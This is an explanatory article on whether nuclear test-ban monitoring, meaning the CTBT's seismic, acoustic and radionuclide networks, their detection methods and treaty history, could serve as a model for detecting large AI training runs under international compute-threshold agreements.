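# Nuclear test-ban monitoring as a model for detecting large AI training runs

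## What is being compared, and why?

Nuclear test-ban monitoring is the detection of nuclear explosions from a distance, as a check on treaties that forbid them. Its main instrument today is the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensor stations established under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. In recent years, several researchers have drawn on the history of nuclear verification to ask how states that agreed to limit the very large computations that produce advanced AI systems could know whether the others were complying. Test bans are an appealing model because a seismometer in one country can register an explosion in another without anyone's permission. It is much less clear whether outsiders could detect a large AI computation in the same way, and the answer depends on physical details.

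### Nuclear tests and the treaties that ban them

A nuclear test is the detonation of a nuclear device to learn how it behaves. In a fission device, conventional explosives drive plutonium or uranium together until neutrons multiply faster than they escape. Each neutron that splits a nucleus frees two or three more, so the number of splittings roughly doubles every hundredth of a microsecond, and the device blows itself apart in about a microsecond.

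The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases. Physicists state it in tons or kilotons of TNT, a common chemical explosive. One kiloton is by convention 4.184 × 10¹² joules, the energy released by the fission of a little under 60 grams of plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and the largest test, a Soviet one in 1961, reached about 50,000 kilotons. Yield has no natural minimum. A designer can make the reaction die out after it has released no more energy than a few kilograms of TNT, and much of the argument about test bans comes from that fact.

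States test nuclear weapons because a design that works on paper may fail in practice. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing its design, which fired one piece of uranium into another and left little to go wrong. The plutonium bomb depended on a precisely symmetrical inward shock, and American scientists did not trust it until they had set one off in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the first nuclear test. The same reasoning applies to later, more compact weapons. In its fact sheet *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that a newcomer who cannot test is at a serious disadvantage, and that even an established nuclear power could not field a new model with full confidence. A ban burdens the United States less than other states because it has carried out the most tests, and since 1992 it has maintained its arsenal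 using old data and computer simulation. A test ban leaves existing weapons in place but restricts what states can learn about new ones.

Governments have tightened the restriction in stages:

- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It leaves underground tests alone, so long as their debris stays inside the testing state's borders.
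- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, bans underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the Hiroshima yield. A companion treaty of 1976 deals with explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation.
- The CTBT of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, for weapons or for anything else, with no lower limit. It is not yet in force.

Each successive test-ban treaty made compliance harder to check. Under the 1963 treaty, monitors had to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater or in space. The 1974 treaty let both parties keep testing underground up to a size limit, so monitors had to measure explosions accurately enough to tell 140 kilotons from 170. The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, so the question is how small an explosion monitors can detect.

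### Training runs and compute thresholds

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random, and the developer finds better values by training the model. The developer's computers run the model on a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with more text for weeks or months. This whole computation is called a training run.

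Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. The letters stand for "floating-point operation", which means one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that scientific calculators use. For models that produce text there is a serviceable rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one in the training text. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four trace the error back through the model. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 20,000 specialised chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would take 87 days. For comparison, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the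 most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

That many chips need a data centre, which is one or more buildings with racks of processors, a fast network that lets them share one computation, a large electricity supply, and a cooling system. Companies use the same buildings to run finished models for customers (called inference) and for a good deal of computing unrelated to AI.

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law or agreement would restrict a training run or require its developer to report it. Domestic rules already use them: the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers have extra duties, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, asked for reports above 10²⁶. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that the size of a run is sometimes a proxy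 for the risk from the resulting system. Wasil and colleagues defend thresholds as a relatively simple measure, given that no single measure is perfect. A developer can also work out the FLOP before the run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Computation needs chips, which an inspector can count. Baker (2023) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that data and algorithms, the other two ingredients of AI progress, are much harder to track.

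Baker adds that a computation threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering the same risk, because improving algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less and less computation. This condition has no counterpart in the nuclear case, since a kiloton is the same amount of explosive energy now as it was in 1963.

A compute threshold is closest in legal form to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. It permits training runs up to a stated size and forbids larger ones, so the verifier has to measure an activity that is legal and very common. A ban on all training would be easier to define, but few people who write about verification are asking for one.

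### The analogy as a claim that could be false

People who hope to detect training runs as seismologists detect tests are relying on three propositions:

1. The dangerous activity has a physical signature that whoever carries it out cannot avoid producing.
2. Outsiders can sense that signature without permission.
3. Whatever is too small for them to sense is too small to matter.

For nuclear tests, all three are respectable, but none is beyond dispute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the treaty's organisation in Vienna is confident of detecting "any militarily relevant nuclear test anywhere on the planet". By saying "militarily relevant", the organisation allows that smaller tests may go undetected and assumes that they don't matter. Governments have argued for about seventy years about which tests are too small to matter, and about whether a state could muffle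 a large test enough to make it look like a small one.

The obvious candidates for a training run's signature are electricity and heat. Suppose that each chip in the example above draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Over 87 days the run uses about 2.25 × 10¹⁴ joules, equivalent to 54 kilotons of TNT, or more than three Hiroshima bombs. But a bomb releases its energy in a microsecond and shakes the ground, while the data centre releases it over three months as warm air and water. A data centre that only answers customers' questions gives off the same sort of heat, so even if a large data centre is visible from outside, a training run may not be.

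The proposition about smallness has a different weak point. A hidden nuclear test gives the cheating state some knowledge about a weapon, which it must then build in numbers, whereas a hidden training run produces the finished system, whose parameters can be copied almost for free. How much a single missed violation matters is therefore a separate question for AI.

### Who has drawn on nuclear verification

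Baker's account of the history is still the fullest, and he wrote it mostly as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. He sorts nuclear agreements into three groups by what they restrict. Most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency audit their declared stocks of uranium and plutonium. The American and Soviet missile treaties relied at first on satellites and later also on inspectors who measured the missiles. Test bans rely mainly on distant sensors. Baker finds that the strongest system in each group has had no known major failure, and that there is no clear case of a test-ban violation. This is encouraging, but by his count the systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and a test that nobody noticed would not appear in the record.

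His lessons for AI come chiefly from the audits. He imagines chips with built-in mechanisms, such as a log that shows any tampering. Inspectors would visit and check these chips somewhat as they now check nuclear material. He argues that, with enough preparation, the obstacles of secrecy, cost and missing precedent would be no worse than ones states have already overcome. He takes a smaller political point from test bans, that states kept adding remote sensors while the CTBT lacked the ratifications it needed. In an appendix, he concedes that AI has "no obvious analogues" to the particles that uranium enrichment scatters, which inspectors can detect some distance away.

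Wasil and colleagues come closer to the test-ban idea. They sort ten verification methods by how much cooperation each needs. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, and they call these "national technical means", a term from arms control. Two of the five rely on physical measurement from outside, through satellite and infrared images of data centres and readings of electricity use. The other three are whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. One of their precedents is nuclear. The Open Nuclear Network, a private group, used commercial satellite pictures to spot new tunnelling at Lop Nur, China's test site. They also offer a useful standard for success, which is that a warning should be reliable and come before the cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. They call these methods a valuable starting point but admit that coarse readings of electricity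 use may reveal only large violations.

Scher and Thiergart, in a report dated November 2024 and released more widely in June 2025, are more sceptical of remote monitoring. They would track chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They argue that covert sites may be hard to find, and that developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, so a cheat might not need a large site. Very few companies can make the chips, so a verifier could start by counting the chips those companies produce.

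*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), from an Oxford-led group, similarly separates unilateral verification, which a state can do on its own with satellites and spies, from cooperative verification, in which the other side helps to show that it is complying. Unilateral methods can show the broad outline of a rival's investment in computing and power, and they make it risky to leave a site off a declaration, but they cannot reliably show what the chips are computing. To check that, the group proposes putting verification hardware into data centres and having the parties build a neutral data centre together, where each could check the other's claims without seeing its secrets. The group judges that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. Its nuclear precedent is the 1987 treaty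 by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles, a bargain made possible by new ways of checking missiles.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. It argues that nuclear verification works because it rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard, and that no such measurement would reveal a harmful AI system before it does harm. This is a good objection to treaties about how AI systems behave. It has less force against a limit on the size of training runs because FLOP can at least be counted, which is a large part of why compute thresholds appeal to people who think about verification.

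None of these proposals makes distant sensing its main support, although distant sensing is what gives the test-ban model its charm.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

The United States and China would matter most to any such agreement. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for warning each other of incidents, as ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

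The terms that the United States and China have announced set no limit on training runs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to Bessent, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

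The incident channel would also depend on each side reporting honestly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a comparable position in 1963. They agreed on a hotline in June and signed the first test ban in August, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them.

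## How does the monitoring system recognise a nuclear explosion?

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the rock around it, and radioactive gas may seep out of the ground over the following days. An explosion in the sea or the air sends out sound and scatters radioactive debris. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, runs the International Monitoring System, which has four networks of stations to detect these effects. Once complete, the system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations had passed certification, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

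| Network | Stations planned | What the instruments measure | Time for a signal to travel 5,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Movement of the ground | About 8 minutes |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | About an hour |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air | About 4½ hours |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure noble gases | Radioactive dust and gas in the air | Several days, with the wind |

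The system relies mainly on its seismic network, because a state that wanted to test in secret would probably do it underground. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a handbook chapter written mostly by the organisation's staff, explain that a test in the atmosphere would release unmistakable amounts of infrasound and radioactivity. Sound and radioactivity would also reveal a test under water. Every nuclear explosion since 1980 has been underground.

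### Waves through rock

An explosion in rock pushes outward and starts a pressure wave, which squeezes and stretches the rock along its direction of travel. Seismologists call this a P wave (for "primary", because it arrives first). S waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at a little over half the speed. Both are body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves are slower and travel along the Earth's surface. For a source a few hundred kilometres away, each second between the arrival of the P wave and the S wave corresponds to about 8 kilometres, so seismologists can estimate the distance to the source from a single station's recording.

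A seismometer in a vault or borehole can measure ground movements of less than a millionth of a millimetre. But wind, traffic and ocean waves constantly shake the ground, and this noise hides weak signals. To detect them, the system uses arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres, or up to about 60 kilometres in the largest. Thirty of the 50 primary stations are arrays.

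A passing wave reaches the sensors of an array at slightly different times. Software shifts the recordings so that the wave lines up and then adds them together. With N sensors, the signal becomes N times larger. The noise differs from one sensor to the next and partly cancels, so it grows only by the square root of N. The signal therefore stands out better by a factor of

N / √N = √N

which is 4 for an array of 16 sensors. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so a factor of 4 lets the array detect events about 0.6 magnitude units smaller than a single sensor could. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, points out that the real gain is lower, partly because the signals don't line up perfectly.

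The time shifts also show which direction the wave came from and how fast it crossed the array. A wave from a distant source comes up steeply, so it reaches all the sensors at nearly the same time and seems to cross the array at 11 kilometres per second or more. P waves from nearer sources cross at roughly 6 to 11 kilometres per second, and S waves at 3 to 6. The software treats anything slower as noise. A station with only one seismometer has to infer the direction from how the ground moves, which is much less accurate.

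Primary stations send their data continuously to the data centre in Vienna. Auxiliary stations store theirs, and the centre requests a particular stretch when the primary stations have detected an event worth locating more precisely.

### Sound in the sea and the air

Eleven stations are enough to monitor the world's oceans because sound travels so well in them. Sound slows with depth as the water gets colder, then speeds up as the pressure rises, and in most oceans it is slowest roughly a kilometre down. Sound waves above or below that depth bend back towards it, so they can cross an ocean without losing much energy to the surface or the sea floor.

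Six of the stations have underwater microphones (hydrophones) floating in this layer, in groups of three about 2 kilometres apart. Islands block sound, so a typical station has one group on each side of its island. The other five use seismometers on steep-sided islands, where sound from the sea turns into vibrations in the ground. Coyne and colleagues call this mixture a compromise, because the seismometers are much cheaper but worse at identifying explosions.

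Infrasound is sound too low for people to hear. Each infrasound station uses an array of at least four sensitive barometers to measure pressure changes that take between a quarter of a second and 50 seconds to repeat. Pipes around the barometers average out gusts of wind. The sound travels far because it bounces between the ground and layers of the atmosphere about 50 and 120 kilometres up. When a meteor exploded over Russia in 2013, 17 infrasound stations recorded it, according to *Verification and Monitoring* (2023) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. Like the seismic stations, they measured a release of energy, but their data alone could not show whether it was nuclear.

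### From a signal to an event

All these data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The states that host the stations also own and operate them, so a state planning a test might alter its own recordings. Equipment at each station therefore digitally signs the data, using a secret key inside a tamper-resistant device, so that computers in Vienna can check that nobody has changed the data on the way. Sensors also report whether anyone has opened the vault. A host could still switch its station off, but the gap in the data would be visible, and stations in other countries would keep recording.

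Suppose someone sets off an underground explosion 5,000 kilometres from a primary array. The P wave arrives after about 8 minutes, and the recording should reach Vienna within another five. Software there processes the data in ten-minute blocks. It filters out frequencies with too much noise, combines the sensors' signals for many possible directions, and compares the average size of the signal over one second with the average over about a minute. When the ratio passes a preset level, usually between 3 and 6, the software registers a detection. It then measures the signal's exact arrival time, size, direction and apparent speed.

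One detection may be nothing more than a local disturbance. The software therefore looks for a place and time of origin that would account for detections at several stations. This is difficult because more than 100 earthquakes happen on a typical day and their waves overlap. Once it has a candidate, it adjusts the latitude, longitude, depth and time to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ [(observed − predicted) / uncertainty]²

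The observations are arrival times, directions and apparent speeds. Dividing by the uncertainty gives the most weight to the most reliable measurements. The software repeats the calculation until the estimated location changes by less than half a kilometre and the estimated time by less than half a second. It also draws an ellipse on the map that should contain the true location nine times out of ten.

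A candidate counts as an event if its detections score enough points. A P wave at a primary array scores 1.0 point for its arrival time, 0.4 for its direction and 0.4 for its apparent speed. An automatic list requires 3.55 points, so P waves at two arrays are enough, with a total of 3.6. The final bulletin requires 4.6, which takes three arrays. P waves at three stations with single seismometers score only 4.2, so those stations need another usable wave. Auxiliary stations improve the location but add no points.

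The centre issues three automatic lists of events before anyone looks at the data. The first comes out within an hour, as CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes. The centre then requests data from auxiliary stations near the events and waits for the slower infrasound signals. It issues the second list within four hours and the third within six.

Human analysts then examine every event in the third list. They remove false events, separate events that the software has merged, correct locations and search for anything it missed. According to the CTBTO, this review roughly halves the number of events. Kitov estimates that only about 60% of the events in the final bulletin came from the automatic list, which means analysts found the rest by other means. In 2025, experts from the member states approved a new program, NET-VISA, to replace the software that assembles events. It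 uses machine learning and works out statistically which events best explain the recorded signals.

The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The centre currently aims to publish it within ten days, and will aim for two days once the treaty is in force. Graham and Le Bras's *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* counts 666,465 events between 2000 and 2020. All six North Korean nuclear tests are among them.

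### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Nearly every event in the bulletin is an earthquake or a mine blast. Seismologists can often tell an earthquake from an explosion because in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, while an explosion pushes rock outward from a point. Four tests rely on this difference.

Comparing P waves with S waves helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The slipping rock in an earthquake produces strong S waves, while an explosion produces mostly P waves. A perfectly spherical explosion in uniform rock would produce no S waves. Real explosions produce some because P waves partly turn into S waves when they meet layers and cracks, and because the explosion can release stress already stored in the rock. The CTBTO compares two recordings from a station in South Korea. The recording of North Korea's 2006 nuclear test shows large P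 waves followed by much smaller S waves, while the recording of a 2002 earthquake in the same region shows small P waves followed by much larger S waves. Comparing P and S waves works best at high frequencies, which fade quickly with distance, so the station needs to be fairly close to the event.

Seismologists help distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing two magnitudes. They measure the body-wave magnitude, mb, from P waves with a period of about one second, and the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. An explosion acts over a smaller area and a shorter time than a slipping fault, so it puts relatively less energy into these long waves. For the same mb, an explosion therefore has a smaller Ms, often by about one unit. Coyne and colleagues call this comparison the most effective test the data centre has.

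The deepest hole ever drilled reaches about 12 kilometres, so a seismic event well below that must be natural. Seismologists find an event's depth partly from waves that first travel up to the surface and bounce back down, arriving slightly after the direct P wave. Depth can rule out an explosion for many earthquakes, but it can't confirm one, because plenty of earthquakes are shallow too.

**First motion.** An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every station should be upward. An earthquake pushes the rock towards some stations and pulls it away from others. The test is simple and convincing when the first movement is clear, but noise often hides that movement when the signal is weak.

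All four tests become less useful as events get smaller, and the surface-wave test shows this most clearly. The data centre calculates

Ms = log₁₀(A / T) + B

where A is the height of the surface wave in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), T is the time it takes to repeat in seconds, and B is a correction for distance. For a source 6,700 kilometres away, B is about 3.2. An explosion with an mb of 4 might have an Ms of about 3. At that distance, its surface waves would move the ground by about 12 nanometres over 20 seconds. With an Ms of 2, the movement would be just over 1 nanometre, the width of a few atoms. Background noise hides so small a movement even at a quiet site.

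Signals from smaller events also reach fewer stations. This makes the depth less certain, because seismologists have fewer arrival times and may not see the reflected waves. High-frequency S waves may be too weak to distinguish from the noise, so seismologists can only set a minimum value for the ratio of P to S. A network can therefore detect and locate an event without providing enough data to show whether it was an explosion.

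The data centre runs several such tests automatically after publishing the Reviewed Event Bulletin, in order to remove events that are clearly natural. For events at sea it can also use the underwater sound, since an explosion in the water produces a different signal from an earthquake beneath the seabed. Computer screening only removes events that look natural, and what is left is a long way from being a list of suspected explosions. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, reviewed 25 years of results. (The initials stand for the bulletins after and before screening.) They expect a typical year to divide as follows:

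- The tests remove 32% of events as natural or otherwise irrelevant to the treaty.
- Another 35% have an mb below 3.5, and the centre doesn't apply the tests to them.
- For 19%, there are too few data for any test.
- The remaining 14% go through at least one test without qualifying for removal.

About two-thirds of all events therefore stay on the list after screening. The centre records around 36,000 events a year, so the last group alone contains about 5,000, almost all of them surely earthquakes and mine blasts. The tests remove a much larger share of large events than of small ones. They remove about 45% of events with an mb between 3.5 and 4 and lack data for 38%. They remove about 95% of the largest events and lack data for only 2%.

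Villagrán and colleagues also report that the centre calculates the ratio of P to S waves but does not use it for screening. A working group of the member states decided against it because the test raised the risk of screening out a real explosion. This was a sensible choice for an automatic system, because an earthquake left on the list only takes up some of an analyst's time, whereas a state relying on the list may never look at an explosion that was removed.

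### Proof that an explosion was nuclear

None of the tests described so far can distinguish a nuclear explosion from an equally large chemical one in the same place. A thousand tons of chemical explosive would shake the ground in much the same way as a one-kiloton bomb. This hardly matters for very large explosions, since nobody is going to put a hundred thousand tons of chemical explosive underground. For small ones, the only remote proof is radioactive material that could have come only from splitting nuclei.

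Each radionuclide station draws at least 12,000 cubic metres of air a day through a filter, and a detector then measures the gamma rays from the trapped dust. Every radioactive isotope (a variety of an element with a particular number of neutrons) gives off gamma rays with characteristic energies, so the measurement identifies the isotopes present. Eighty-four isotopes are relevant to the treaty. The station collects dust for a day, waits up to another day for short-lived natural radioactivity to die away, and then measures the gamma rays for most of a third day. If the result looks unusual, one of the 16 laboratories can measure the same filter again.

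Dust is less helpful after an underground test because most of it stays in the rock. Noble gases are more likely to escape through cracks to the surface, because they hardly react with anything and so don't stick to the rock. Rain doesn't wash them out of the air either. Xenon is the most useful because fission produces a lot of it, in forms that last long enough to travel but not so long that they build up in the atmosphere for years.

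A noble-gas station separates xenon from at least 10 cubic metres of air, which contain less than one cubic centimetre of the gas. The station must be able to detect xenon-133 at levels as low as one decay every 1,000 seconds per cubic metre of air, or about 650 atoms per cubic metre.

The difficulty is that nuclear reactors release xenon too. So do plants that make radioactive isotopes for hospitals. To tell the sources apart, the stations measure four forms of xenon, which decay at different rates:

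| Isotope | Time for half of it to decay |
|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9 hours |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days |
| Xenon-131m | 12 days |

(The letter m marks a nucleus with extra energy.)

Fission produces xenon-135 and xenon-133 in roughly equal numbers. If an explosion made them all at once, xenon-135 would at first give off about 14 times as much radiation, because it decays 14 times faster. A reactor runs for months, and after a few weeks each isotope decays as quickly as fission replaces it, so the two are about equally radioactive. Neutrons in the reactor also destroy xenon-135, which lowers its share further. A high ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 therefore points to an explosion. A full calculation is more complicated, because most of the xenon forms from radioactive iodine in the hours after the explosion.

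Medical-isotope plants are harder to rule out. They irradiate uranium for several days and then dissolve it, which releases the xenon. Six days is long enough for xenon-135 to reach its steady level, but xenon-133 gets only a little over halfway. The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 is then nearly 2, so a plant's release resembles an explosion's more than a reactor's does. An explosion's ratio falls quickly as the xenon-135 decays, and passes through the same value within about two days. Analysts therefore compare xenon-133m with xenon-131m as well. Xenon-131m builds up slowly, so a long-running reactor contains a larger share of it than a fresh explosion does.

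Radioactive xenon works well for identifying a nuclear explosion only if the station detects several of its isotopes. After a week, xenon-135 has halved more than 18 times and is practically gone. A station may then find only xenon-133, which could have come from many sources. The CTBTO therefore also studies the normal xenon background, and in 2025 it had three transportable detectors in Japan for that purpose.

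To find out where the gas came from, analysts use a computer model and weather records to trace the sampled air back hour by hour, spreading it out to allow for mixing. The resulting map shows where and when the gas could have been released, and how large the release would have had to be. The map often covers a huge area. Detections at other stations narrow it down, and so do stations that should have detected the gas but didn't. If seismic stations have already located a suspicious event, analysts only need to check whether gas from that place could have reached the station when it was detected.

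Coyne and colleagues describe radionuclide monitoring as the only one of the four technologies that can confirm an explosion as nuclear, but it can't do so if the rock seals the gas in. After North Korea's 2009 test, the network detected clear seismic signals but no xenon that anyone could link to the test. Failing to find xenon is therefore only weak evidence against a nuclear explosion, although finding it is strong evidence for one.

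### Who decides what happened

Even when the evidence is strong, the data centre does not declare that a state has carried out a nuclear test. The treaty (CTBTO, 2023) instructs the organisation's secretariat to process, analyse and report the data. The secretariat must give all member states equal access to everything, including the raw recordings, and explain its methods to any state that asks. Each state is responsible for what it does with the data. It may also use its own satellites, seismometers and other intelligence if it respects international law.

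This arrangement spares the staff in Vienna from accusing one of the governments they work for, but it means that a state needs experts who can read a seismogram. Many states have a national data centre for this work, and the CTBTO provides software and training. The bulletins are much easier to use. Villagrán and colleagues found only 15 subscriptions to the screened bulletin, compared with 117 to the Reviewed Event Bulletin, so most users evidently prefer to start from the longer list.

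Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a violation will be able to ask the suspected state for an explanation or take the matter to the organisation's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. The council may ask a state to correct the problem, and in urgent cases it may inform the United Nations. Governments make these decisions, and they can disagree even when they have the same recordings, as they do over an alleged Chinese test at Lop Nur in June 2020.

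## How was the system built before the treaty was in force?

States have built about nine-tenths of the International Monitoring System under a treaty that is not yet in force. They could do this because scientists had designed and tested much of the network before diplomats agreed on the treaty's text. The states that signed the treaty then set up a temporary body to build and run the network, and that body is still at work 30 years later.

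### Twenty years of rehearsal

The idea of a worldwide network dates from 1958, when experts from East and West met in Geneva to study how governments could check compliance with a test ban. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 stations on land, each with about ten seismometers, but nobody built them. More meetings followed. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that after one in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete and that they wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), whose members included Console, an Italian seismologist.

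The group's job was to specify a network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data and the centres to analyse it. Diplomats dealt with whether to ban tests, so governments that disagreed about a ban could still send seismologists. The United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan took part in the early sessions, although India and Pakistan have not signed the treaty.

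In the 1970s, the group had to work with telex lines that carried about 80 bits per second. A single seismometer produces 320 bits per second if it takes 20 samples a second at 16 bits each. The group therefore divided the data into two levels. For Level I, an analyst at each station measured every signal on the recording by eye and sent only the results, such as the arrival time and size of the wave. Level II was the recording itself, which a station would send only on request, much as auxiliary stations do today.

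The first worldwide trial, in 1984, used mainly Level I data. The measurements travelled over the World Meteorological Organization's existing telecommunication network for weather services. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Huszar and colleagues) reports that thirty-seven countries sent data. In the second trial, in 1991, stations also sent recordings over faster links, and the traffic reached 3.1 megabytes a day, compared with about 36 gigabytes a day in the present system. Up to four experimental centres analysed the data across the two trials, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. Because there were centres in both Moscow and Arlington, neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis.

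For the third trial, the group replaced the four centres with one, in Arlington. It planned for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, not far from the 50 and 120 the treaty later specified. Full-scale operation began on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996), the group's first scientific secretary. More than 50 countries ran stations, supplied data or sent staff. The centre published a reviewed list of events every day, on the timetable planned for the treaty. By February 2000 its lists contained 99,212 events. That is about 19,000 a year, a little over half the number Vienna now records.

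Diplomats negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996, and for roughly the last 20 months they could watch a working network. The trial continued after the talks ended, which gave the new organisation in Vienna time to take over. The Arlington centre transferred its software there in stages, finishing in early 2002, and many members of the group later worked for the organisation or represented their governments in its technical meetings.

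The trials showed that rival states could share data and that one centre could compile that data into a daily list. They were a much weaker test of whether the network could detect a state that was cheating, because the signals came mainly from earthquakes and nobody was trying to hide anything.

### Forty-four states with a veto

The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day. It will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. The 44 are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the disarmament conference and were on the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of states with nuclear power or research reactors (CTBTO, *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat*, 2025). Because all 44 must ratify, no nuclear-armed state on the list is bound while another stays free to test, but any one of the 44 can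 keep the treaty from entering into force.

Nine ratifications are missing, as AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) sets out:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. (The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.)
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

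Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012. The only change since then is that Russia withdrew its ratification, so the treaty is further from entering into force than it was 14 years ago. States that have ratified hold regular conferences on how to speed up its entry into force, most recently in September 2025, but they can only urge the others to join. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, would like China, Russia and the United States to ratify together so that none has to go first. Six more states would still have to ratify.

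### Building it anyway

The monitoring system could be built despite the 44-state rule because the treaty also requires the system to be ready to operate on the day the treaty enters into force, which means building and testing it beforehand. On 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories set up a preparatory commission to do this. Its staff started work in Vienna the following March.

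The commission's mandate includes "provisional operation" of the stations and the data centre. The provisional period lasts until the treaty enters into force, which has no set date, so the commission has been able to run a full monitoring service as part of its preparatory work. People call the commission the CTBTO, but the permanent organisation with that name will exist only once the treaty is in force.

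A state becomes a member of the commission by signing the treaty, whether or not it ratifies. The United States, China, Iran, Israel and Egypt are therefore members and can receive the data. The treaty has 188 signatories. Tonga ratified it in the summer of 2026, bringing the number of ratifications to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

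The network grew quickly at first. About 20 of its stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and more than 100 contributed to the analysis of the sixth in 2017. Over the six tests, the CTBTO went from locating the explosion within an area of 800 square kilometres to locating it within about 100, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025). Some of that improvement must be because the later explosions were larger, but the extra stations also helped.

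By 2017 the system was nearly 90% complete, and progress since then has been slow. In the two years to mid-2025, the CTBTO certified only one more station. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, put the total in February at 307 certified facilities out of 337. The Seismological Society of America gives 307 out of 321, but the 307 includes 14 laboratories and the 321 counts only stations. At the end of 2025 the position was as follows:

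| Type of facility | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide stations | 73 | 80 |
| Laboratories | 14 | 16 |

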